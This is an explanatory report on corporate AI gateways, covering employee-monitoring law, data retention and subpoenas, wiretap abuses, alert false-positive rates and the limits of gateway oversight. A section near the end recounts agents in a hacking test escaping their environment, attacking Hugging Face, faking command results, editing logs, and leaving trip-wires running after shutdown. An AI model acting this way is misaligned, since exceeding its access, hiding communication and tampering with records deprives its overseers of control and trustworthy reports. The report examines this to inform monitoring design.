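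Careful employees will keep such questions on their own phones. That doesn't help much with a coding agent, which opens files on its own and may come across a sick note or a draft resignation letter in the same folder as the code. Because developers sign in to the gateway, each prompt the agent sends may carry the developer's name.

A stored log can also be searched for purposes nobody had in mind when logging was turned on. A company might start keeping prompts to catch leaked passwords, and a year later a manager could search an employee's prompts for a reason to fire them.

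### What European law requires

A private company in Romania banned personal use of its computers and asked an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It then monitored the account and found conversations with his brother and his fiancée, according to the American Society of International Law. The company dismissed him in 2007, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

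In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence (European Court of Human Rights, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). The Romanian courts had not established whether the company told Bărbulescu in advance that it might monitor his messages, according to the court's *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

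The judges set out criteria for national authorities to apply rather than forbidding monitoring, according to Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017). An employer should give clear notice before monitoring starts. It needs a legitimate reason, and a stronger one for reading messages than for recording that somebody sent them. The authorities should also ask how much the employer read, how many people saw it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what the employee suffered as a result, and what safeguards were in place.

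A work-only rule for AI tools would not entitle a European company to read whatever its staff type. In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the employer had a similar rule, and the European Court of Human Rights still held that employees keep a right to private life at work. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than companies, so an employee would normally have to sue in a national court first.

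Data protection law applies to the employer directly. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, and employees' consent will rarely do, because people who fear for their jobs can't freely refuse. The most detailed recent advice on inspecting staff traffic is the *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which covers web proxies that block dangerous or forbidden sites. An employer can rely on its legitimate interest in security, provided it weighs that interest against those of its staff. The GDPR's general duty to keep data secure does not by itself oblige a company to install such a proxy, so an employer can't answer an employee's objection just by citing that duty.

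The recommendation isn't binding, and it leaves out products that inspect outgoing data for leaks, so it doesn't directly cover an AI gateway that searches prompts for secrets. But a company could try to apply its principles.

| CNIL's advice for web proxies | How well it transfers to an AI gateway |
|---|---|
| Leave low-risk sites encrypted, such as those of banks, health services and public authorities | Badly, because questions about health and about code go to the same address |
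| Do not keep the content of requests unless they contain malware | It would rule out storing all prompts as a matter of routine |
| Keep access logs for six months to a year, or justify a longer period | Well, for records of user, model, time and cost |
| Send the vendor only a site's domain name when asking it to categorise the site | Badly, because a vendor has to read a prompt to categorise it |
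| Hide users' identities from the vendor where possible | Well, since a filter rarely needs to know who is asking |
| Tell each user how the system works, including that it applies when they work from home | Well |

A company's web proxy can leave a private session encrypted because the destination address is visible before decryption. An AI gateway can identify a private prompt only by reading it. The company can then discard the prompt or hide it from managers, but the gateway will already have read it.

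CNIL also advises employers to consult staff representatives, even where the law doesn't require it, and to have the system's administrators sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement is easy to arrange but often overlooked. It matters because the people best placed to read a colleague's prompts are usually the few engineers who look after the server.

### Weaker limits in the United States

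American employers have much more freedom. Federal wiretap law allows interception when one party to a communication has consented, and employees commonly consent by accepting the company's computer policy. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. But the notice can be very broad, and employers can comply with the notice law even if a less intrusive method would have worked.

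The two systems can reach very different results. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a manager had sent unprofessional remarks to a supervisor over the company's email system. Pillsbury had assured staff that it would not use their emails as grounds for dismissal, but it dismissed the manager over the remarks. A federal court in Pennsylvania threw out the manager's claim, finding no reasonable expectation of privacy in the messages. Pillsbury won despite its assurance, whereas in Bărbulescu's case the lack of proper notice was enough to put the dismissal in doubt.

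California comes closest to the European approach because its consumer privacy law also protects employees. *Web Filtering* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, recommends the draft of CNIL's guidance to Californian employers, including the advice not to keep the content of decrypted requests. This is the firm's advice, not a court ruling. A multinational that sends everyone's prompts through one gateway will have to use different settings for different countries or give its American staff the European protections too.

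### When an employer has good reason to look

Employers still have legitimate reasons to monitor this traffic. Customers whose records end up in prompts can reasonably expect the company to notice. If a salesperson feeds the client list to a model a week before joining a competitor, the gateway log may be the only evidence, and it could also clear a wrongly suspected colleague. Staff use the company's account for the company's work, and most would accept a search for leaked passwords if someone explained it.

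When a company searches every employee's prompts for something rare, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing client data, and its filter flags 90% of the thieves and only 1% of everybody else. The filter will flag four or five thieves and about 50 innocent people, so roughly eleven out of every twelve people under investigation have done nothing wrong. If each investigation means reading several months of prompts, the company will learn about many innocent employees' illnesses and job searches for each thief it catches. If investigators first see only the passage that set off the alert, they can clear most of the innocent people without reading further.

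Such limits also help the company's own oversight. Employees who think their manager reads their prompts will move to personal accounts, where the gateway records nothing. A company that says plainly what it looks for, and punishes managers who search for anything else, will probably see more of the traffic it cares about.

### Operators who find a second use

A company that rents its gateway also has to consider how the vendor might use its data. Some uses are modest, such as OpenRouter's sorting of a small sample of prompts by subject. But a promise to use data to "improve our services" could cover anything from investigating a failed request to training a new product on customers' prompts. Because the vendor already has access, it may need only a software update and a new paragraph in its privacy policy to start using the data for another purpose.

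In December 2025 Koi Security, a company that checks browser extensions, reported that Urban VPN Proxy was collecting its users' conversations with chatbots. The free extension promised private browsing and advertised "AI protection", which warned people before they sent personal details to a chatbot. It had six million users on Chrome, a 4.7-star rating and a "Featured" badge from Google.

When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of several other services, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the browser functions that send and receive data with its own versions, so every prompt and reply passed through the extension's code. TLS did not prevent this, because the script ran inside the browser, where the conversation is in plaintext. The extension then sent the conversations to Urban VPN's servers, regardless of whether the VPN was connected or the warnings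 were on. Users could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension.

The collection began on 9 July 2025 with version 5.5.0, which browsers installed automatically. Koi found the same code in other extensions from the publisher, including an ad blocker, and counted more than eight million users across the Chrome and Edge stores. This is a count of installations, so it will include some people twice and may include others who never opened a chatbot.

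Urban VPN had disclosed some of this. It stated on its setup screen that it processed "ChatAI communication" to protect users. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that the privacy policy of 25 June, two weeks before the update, listed safe browsing and marketing analytics as purposes. But people who had installed the extension earlier never saw the new setup screen. The developer also declared in the Chrome store listing that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the practice as technically disclosed but outside what users expected, which seems right.

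Koi also says that Urban VPN sold the conversations to advertisers, but the evidence for this is indirect. According to its privacy policy, the company discloses prompts for marketing analytics and shares browsing data with an affiliate, BiScience, which uses that data commercially. Koi, which sells protection against such extensions, did not trace any conversation to a buyer. The collection is much better established, since Koi found it in the extension's code.

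An AI gateway's business customers are in a stronger position than users of a free VPN browser extension. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a company may use it only on the company's instructions, and CNIL advises employers to write this into the contract. The company still has to read updates to the terms. It should also be wary of clauses that let the vendor reuse "de-identified" prompts, because a discussion of an unreleased product still reveals the product after the engineers' names are removed.

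### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

A court can change how long an operator keeps data, whatever the contract says. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the reasoning was that people who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might be more likely to erase their chats.

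According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and also companies that used OpenAI's programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. If such a company's gateway forwarded prompts to OpenAI, OpenAI had to keep them for a lawsuit in which the company played no part. Customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise and education plans were exempt. Customers with zero retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. Zero retention was less of a defence against the intruders in Dragos's study, who could copy prompts as they arrived.

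OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some data from April to September under legal restrictions.

The New York Times sought users' ChatGPT conversations in its lawsuit against OpenAI. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's own account, says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later narrowed to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample excluded business customers and the API, so it should not have included gateway traffic.

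OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The other conversations might also be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections that Wang considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

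In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI again had to remove identifying details first.

These protections help, and nobody was proposing to publish the chats. But removing names and addresses works less well on conversations than on a table of purchases, because somebody who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may be recognisable without a name. The users had no say, and most of them probably never learned whether the sample included their chats.

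A company could face the same demand for its own gateway's log if an employee or competitor sued it. Once an American company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so prompts it meant to delete after 30 days may remain for years. When a company decides to keep a log, it won't know whether the log will help or hurt its case.

### Warrants, and a second place to serve them

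Police have started asking for prompts too. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, reported on a federal search warrant that a court in Maine unsealed that October. The suspected administrator of several child abuse websites had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and described some of the prompts and replies. The government then asked OpenAI for records of the account behind them. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, but they were distinctive enough to search for. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre at Stanford Law School, cautions that this is the first *known* warrant of its kind, since others may still be under seal.

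This is a very strong case for access, because the investigators had a judge's approval and wanted one particular account. But Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt. Police already do similar searches with phone locations, asking for all the devices near a crime scene. After Google began to comply, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation over how far such searches may go with AI.

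Pfefferkorn also argues that the Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 federal law, requires a warrant for prompts and replies, as it does for stored email. OpenAI's policy is to demand a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content. The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is less clear and also mentions subpoenas, which don't require a judge to find probable cause. In one known case, though, the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok.

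Government requests for users' content are still few but are growing quickly. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data, such as names and payment details. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so these requests affect hardly any of them, but the counts exclude American national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges and after a delay.

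Investigators and litigants can seek records from a gateway as well as from the model provider. The gateway's records are sometimes more useful, because the provider may see only the company's account, while the gateway logs who sent the prompt. Providers also direct these requests towards their customers. Anthropic encourages government agencies to approach the customer first where possible, and OpenAI (2026) warns litigants who want an opponent's data that it may object unless they have first tried to get it from the opponent. When the customer is a company with a gateway, the records they seek are usually in the gateway's log.

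The two holders may also respond differently. American law generally stops public communications services from volunteering their users' messages to the police, but a company that runs a gateway only for its own staff is mostly free to hand over its records. It may also be less inclined than OpenAI to hire a lawyer to resist on an employee's behalf, especially if the employee is already in trouble.

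With a hosted router, the second holder of the data may be in another country. Suppose a German company uses an American router to reach a model host in France. Without the router, an American prosecutor would probably have to ask French or German authorities for help. With the router, the prosecutor can serve an order on its operator, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 the order can cover data that an American provider controls but stores in Frankfurt. OpenAI has placed its European users under an Irish subsidiary and treats government requests to the two companies separately (OpenAI, 2025), but that arrangement doesn't bind the operator of a router that handled the prompts on their way to OpenAI.

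A gateway that stores no prompts has much less to hand over, though the names and times in its records can still be useful. Not storing prompts may not prevent future interception, because a wiretap order can require a communications service to help copy messages as they pass. The gateway is a convenient place to copy them because it handles them all in plaintext.

### Wiretap systems that served intruders

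Telephone companies have had such facilities for decades, and unauthorized people have used them. The best-documented case is the tapping of about 100 mobile phones in Greece in 2004 and 2005, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

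Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson telephone exchanges, which needed two pieces of software for lawful wiretapping. One copied calls and sent the copies to a police line. The other was a management program that recorded the court orders staff entered, so an auditor could find unauthorised taps by comparing the taps in operation with those orders. In early 2003, an upgrade installed the copying software on Vodafone's exchanges, but Vodafone had not bought the management program. Its exchanges could now tap phones, but an auditor would have no list of authorised taps to check.

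In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders altered 29 sections of the exchanges' software so they could start the copying function directly. They kept their list of targets in a hidden part of memory and sent copies of the calls to prepaid "shadow" phones. If an operator typed a certain kind of harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped logging and accepted wiretap instructions. Investigators estimated the whole program at about 6,500 lines of code.

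Vodafone and Ericsson found the taps by accident, after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into the failures, and Ericsson found the list of tapped numbers in a routine copy of the exchange's memory. Vodafone's chief executive had the intruders' software removed at once, which almost certainly warned them before the police could trace the shadow phones. Much of the other evidence was lost because the exchanges kept transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data, and a later upgrade wiped the access records. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. They note that phone companies were already analysing call records closely for marketing, and that the same analysis might have exposed the taps.

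In the autumn of 2024, the public learned of a much larger operation, in which a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of at least nine American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. That November, the FBI and CISA said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

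Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official who called the wiretap systems one of several targets. They were generally not the intruders' way in, although some accounts describe them as such. At two of the companies, the intruders had been exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system, which the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to have. In those two cases, the required system gave intruders who were already inside something more valuable to find.

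Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that CISA commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that if the study had become public in 2022, Congress would have had time to prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions by imposing security standards on phone companies. His claim is hard to judge. A former official says that one weakness described in the study, in an old signalling system between phone networks, helped the intruders only with some early scouting.

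A wiretap system also contains a list of the people under investigation, which a foreign intelligence service may want more than the calls. In February 2026, the FBI found an intrusion into one of its systems, which stored the numbers that monitored phones had called or received calls from. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) notes that foreign hackers could use such data to learn whom the United States is watching. The intruders got in through a third party, according to an FBI statement in CPO Magazine.

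An AI gateway can reveal similar information. Its filters may list the code names of secret projects to block prompts that mention them, and its settings may show which employees the company is monitoring closely. The Greek exchanges also had a dangerous function that nobody at Vodafone was using or checking. Prompt storage in a gateway can be a function like this, and switching it on takes none of the expertise that the intruders in Athens needed. A company that leaves it off should regularly confirm that it is still off.

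The comparison with phone carriers is misleading in other respects. A carrier handles the calls of millions of people who have no practical alternative, whereas a company's own gateway handles only the traffic of its staff and software. A large hosted router is closer to a carrier and would be a more rewarding target for a foreign intelligence service. The break-ins at AI gateways that companies have publicly described were mostly thefts of keys and computing power. Espionage like Salt Typhoon's is a reasonable fear, but no case at an AI gateway has been documented. The 1994 law also requires American carriers to maintain their wiretap systems, while a company that runs its own gateway can usually decide how much of its staff's conversations to store.

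## What oversight a gateway delivers

A company with a gateway can find out in one place what its AI agents did on a given day. Without one, it has to collect session histories from every developer's laptop and ask each model provider what records it kept. This is the main argument for accepting the risks of theft, altered replies and surveillance that a gateway creates. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the company's AI traffic goes through the gateway and whether anyone acts on what it records.

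### The case for a central view

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that governing AI agents requires information about who uses them, where, how and why. An agent can take several consequential actions before a person notices, and some problems appear only when many agents act at once. For example, a great many agents moving money quickly could crash a market, even though one agent doing so may do no harm.

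Chan and colleagues assess three measures: identifiers that show which agent made a request, real-time monitoring that flags or stops behaviour as it happens, and activity logs for later investigation. A company's gateway can provide all three by giving each agent its own credential, checking its requests and recording them. A company can also monitor without logging, which Chan and colleagues compare to a chat service that deletes harmful messages but keeps no chat history.

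*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training and running AI models. These companies could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks already check customers' identities and question suspicious payments.

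The comparison with gateways is limited. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, although they note that the same roles could help there. Their scheme also relies mainly on billing and technical data, which a provider can use without reading customers' code. A gateway's operator can claim the same privacy protection if the gateway records only users, models and costs, but not if it searches prompts.

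Both papers raise concerns about the power intermediaries would gain. Chan and colleagues warn that a few compute providers dominate the market, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society, and that attackers could get sensitive information from providers with lax security. They suggest giving each party only the detail and records it needs, and they call for more research rather than immediate adoption. Heim and colleagues warn that the cost of complying could strengthen the largest cloud companies, and that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained.

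Heim and colleagues also point out that a compute provider that develops AI itself has a motive to help hide violations. A company that runs its own gateway is in a similar position because it is checking its own conduct. The gateway helps the company's managers control staff and agents but gives outsiders little assurance unless they can examine the records.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can record their own activity automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to check than human staff. But they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, so software has to do most of the checking.

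### Finding unapproved AI use

A gateway makes unapproved AI use on the company's own network easier to spot. Once all approved software reaches the models through the gateway, if a program on any other machine contacts a model provider, it is probably misconfigured or unapproved. The firewall can usually log or block the connection without decrypting it. The gateway can't detect an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot on a personal phone.

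This doesn't work as well for chatbots in a browser, because company accounts and personal accounts connect to the same address. To tell them apart, the company needs an inspection service that uses TLS interception.

Unapproved use is common. Netskope, a vendor of such services, reported in January 2026 that 47% of the people using generative AI at its customers used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. Netskope's figure covers only traffic its product monitors, so it leaves out personal phones. The survey can include phone use, but it relies on people's honesty, and some company policies ban almost all AI use.

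### Stopping sensitive data and harmful tool calls

When a gateway blocks a request, the provider never receives the contents. Filters detect sensitive data best when it has a fixed format. Amazon's access keys begin with one of a few known prefixes, and the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so checking that digit rules out nine in ten random numbers. A filter has much more trouble recognizing a paragraph that describes an unannounced merger in ordinary words.

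Netskope counted an average of 223 data policy violations a month per customer, while the average customer's staff sent about 18,000 prompts a month to AI services. This is also a vendor's figure, and a violation here is a match with a rule, not a confirmed leak. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce 180 alerts from 18,000 harmless prompts. Netskope's filters may be much more accurate than that, but without a false-alarm rate, the count is weak evidence of how much data they protected.

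A gateway can also refuse dangerous tool calls by agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which sets out a security design for agents, warns that a list of permitted tools is not enough, because the details of a call can make a permitted tool harmful. For example, an agent may need permission to change how many copies of a web service are running, but setting the number to zero switches the service off. The gateway in this design therefore checks the combination of agent, user, tool and call details. The servers that carry out the calls enforce some of the same rules, in case a call bypasses the gateway.

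Fixed rules like these are more predictable than filters that evaluate the meaning of a text. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that gathers the relevant facts and then applies its rules to them, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. Engineers can test a rule before deploying it, and investigators can replay an old decision to see why the gateway allowed a request.

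### One hundred violations in a million requests

Suppose a gateway handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are real violations. If its filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent requests, it produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real because there are almost 10,000 innocent requests for every violation.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Time to read them all, at two minutes each |
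|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 36 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 6 hours |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the company would need 42 people to read alerts for eight hours every day. In a year, they would read more than 3.6 million innocent prompts to find about 33,000 violations. At 0.01%, one person could do the work but would still read about 36,500 innocent prompts a year. Some of these prompts will be private, and European law limits how far an employer may go in reading them.

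A company can't simply lower the false-alarm rate, because a filter that flags fewer calls also misses more violations, as Liu and colleagues found when they screened tool calls.

An AI model that rereads the alerts helps if it makes different mistakes from the filter. If the model keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, staff receive 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day. But if the model and the filter react to the same words, the model will repeat many of the filter's errors.

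Coding agents resend the conversation with each request, so a harmless sample password that an agent reads early in a session may set off an alarm on every later request. The gateway should group alerts by session so that staff see one alert instead of dozens.

Automatic blocking saves people from reading the alerts, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If each of the 50 requests in a coding session has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of innocent sessions will be blocked at least once. At 0.01%, about one in 200 will. Automatic blocking is therefore practical for rules that are almost never wrong, such as one that detects the company's own passwords, and much less practical for rules that rely on a model to classify paragraphs as confidential.

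### The logs that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). A system's provider and the organisation using it will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different rule (Articles 19 and 26). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, but a coding agent normally falls outside it.

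These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

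A gateway can supply only some of these logs. If recruitment software uses a model through the gateway, the gateway can record the software's prompts and the model's responses, but not how the software turned those responses into a ranking. The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require every organisation to store every prompt.

### How records explained an attack by 1,200 agents

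In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

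The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and wrote their messages in folder names. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, the notes a model writes for itself as it works.

METR could follow how an idea spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, another reproduced it and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. The agents' reasoning also suggested that they wanted information about how the test was scored more than they wanted the answers, which would have been hard to work out from their actions alone.

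OpenAI supplied these records. A gateway in front of the models could have captured much of the same evidence, but not all of it.

| Evidence | What METR had | Could a model gateway have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | Transcripts, most with small gaps | Yes, if it stored prompts and completions |
| Raw reasoning | Included in the transcripts | Only if the model's operator released it, and major providers often withhold it from customers |
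| Messages between agents | A copy of the main board | Mostly, since they also appeared in tool calls and results |
| Time of each action | Estimates, checked against 20 exact times | Approximately, from the time of each request |
| Commands that really ran | Unreliable where agents had faked them | No |

A gateway's log would have been better than the transcripts in some respects. It would have recorded when each request arrived and would probably have kept activity that disappeared from the transcripts when an agent's environment reset.

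In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had tampered with the system that carried out their tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in its place. A gateway would not have exposed these faked commands, because it receives only what the agent's machine sends back. It would have recorded the same false result as the transcript.

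Some agents realised that they could edit the logs inside their own environment, but that these were not the official record. This is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't reach them. A gateway doesn't guarantee that. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's server clusters, and a gateway log stored there would have been at risk too.

The investigation also shows how hard such records are to use. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. A company that stores every prompt may also need an AI model to read them all in time after an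 incident.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report truly independent. That is too dismissive of findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but the investigators did depend on the company for their evidence. Anyone investigating a company from its own gateway's log would depend on that company in the same way.

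### From an alert to a halt

Better records might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had warnings. OpenAI reports that on 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found the agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

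Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led to the discovery that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for, and the June alert shows that staff can see a warning and let the work continue. To prevent this, OpenAI's new procedure is for staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule works only if serious alerts are rare. With 10,000 false alerts a day, a company would either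 halt its agents constantly or start ignoring the rule.

A gateway makes it easy to cut an agent off once someone decides to act. When an administrator revokes the agent's credential, its next request to the model fails, and without the model the agent can't choose another step. One change can also remove a provider for the whole company, much as OpenRouter dropped three providers for all its customers.

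Each agent needs its own credential so that its access can be revoked without affecting the others. OpenAI's agents shared one for Artifactory, so revoking it would have affected all of them. A company also needs a complete list of what it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that everything using the family of models involved was shut down, but it then found another version, which it had to shut down on 29 July.

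Cutting off the model doesn't undo or stop everything an agent has started. Some of OpenAI's agents set up what METR calls "trip-wires", programs that sent information to the message board after the agent had stopped running. To stop programs like these, the company also has to shut down the machine or its network connection.

### What never reaches the gateway

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A gateway helps mainly with monitoring and investigation, and only for traffic that passes through it.

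*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a gateway can't enforce rules on what an agent does inside an isolated environment for running code. If an agent writes a program and runs it there, the gateway may see the program's text but not what the program does. The agent could also misreport the result.

Some agents run entirely on another company's servers. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions security controls check, notes that Microsoft's Foundry service applies its rules to tool calls within its own platform rather than at a proxy between the agent and the tool. A customer therefore depends on Microsoft's checks and whatever records Microsoft makes available. Similarly, an assistant built into a company's accounting software may send prompts directly from the software maker's servers to a model provider.

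Employees can also download a model and run it on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest using tools as a second checkpoint, with banks and other services refusing agents that lack a trusted identifier. A company can similarly set its databases to accept agents' requests only from its tool gateway. But an agent may get around such a rule by clicking through a website as a person would, instead of using the interface meant for software.

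Even a complete record of the traffic leaves out part of what led to an agent's decision. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Governing AI Agents* cautions that when a model writes down its reasoning, the text may not accurately reflect how the agent reached its decision.

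### When the gateway fails

If a gateway stops working, the company can either block all the AI work that depends on it (failing closed) or let requests go straight to the providers without checks or records (failing open).

tianpan.co's *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a gateway outage is worse than a provider outage. (SPOF stands for "single point of failure".) When a provider goes down, the gateway can switch to another. When the gateway goes down, nothing makes the switch, the provider keys may be locked inside it, and the dashboards that would show the problem go blank. Recovery can cause trouble too, because every waiting application retries at once and the gateway has no saved replies to reuse. The post doesn't document a real outage of this kind, but the risk follows from putting all these functions in one place.

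A gateway can still reduce the total time lost to outages. In a hypothetical case where each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, a company that relies on one provider loses about 88 hours a year. If the company adds a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time and can switch between two such providers whose outages are unrelated, it loses about ten hours a year, nearly all of them because of the gateway. The company has much less downtime in total, but each outage stops all its AI applications at once.

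Failing open keeps people working, but it gives an intruder a way to turn off the monitoring by overloading the gateway. It also requires keeping provider keys outside the gateway, which brings back some of the scattered keys the gateway was meant to replace. Failing closed avoids both problems, but if outages are frequent, staff will look for ways around the gateway and may keep using them afterwards.

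The same choice arises on a smaller scale when a content filter crashes or takes too long, and the gateway must either refuse the request or forward it unchecked. Administrators should find out which their product does, since a filter that fails open may stop protecting anything without causing a visible fault.

A company can choose differently for different kinds of work. A tool that summarises public documents can reasonably continue without the gateway for an hour, while an agent that can change customers' records should stop. For urgent cases, tianpan.co recommends an emergency route straight to the provider that has separately stored credentials and that staff practise using once a quarter. This route skips every check the gateway makes, so few people should be able to open it, and it should close automatically after a set time. The company can then compare the provider's bill for those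 hours with normal use, which may show that somebody sent far more than usual, though not what they sent.

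## Designs that keep oversight with less concentration

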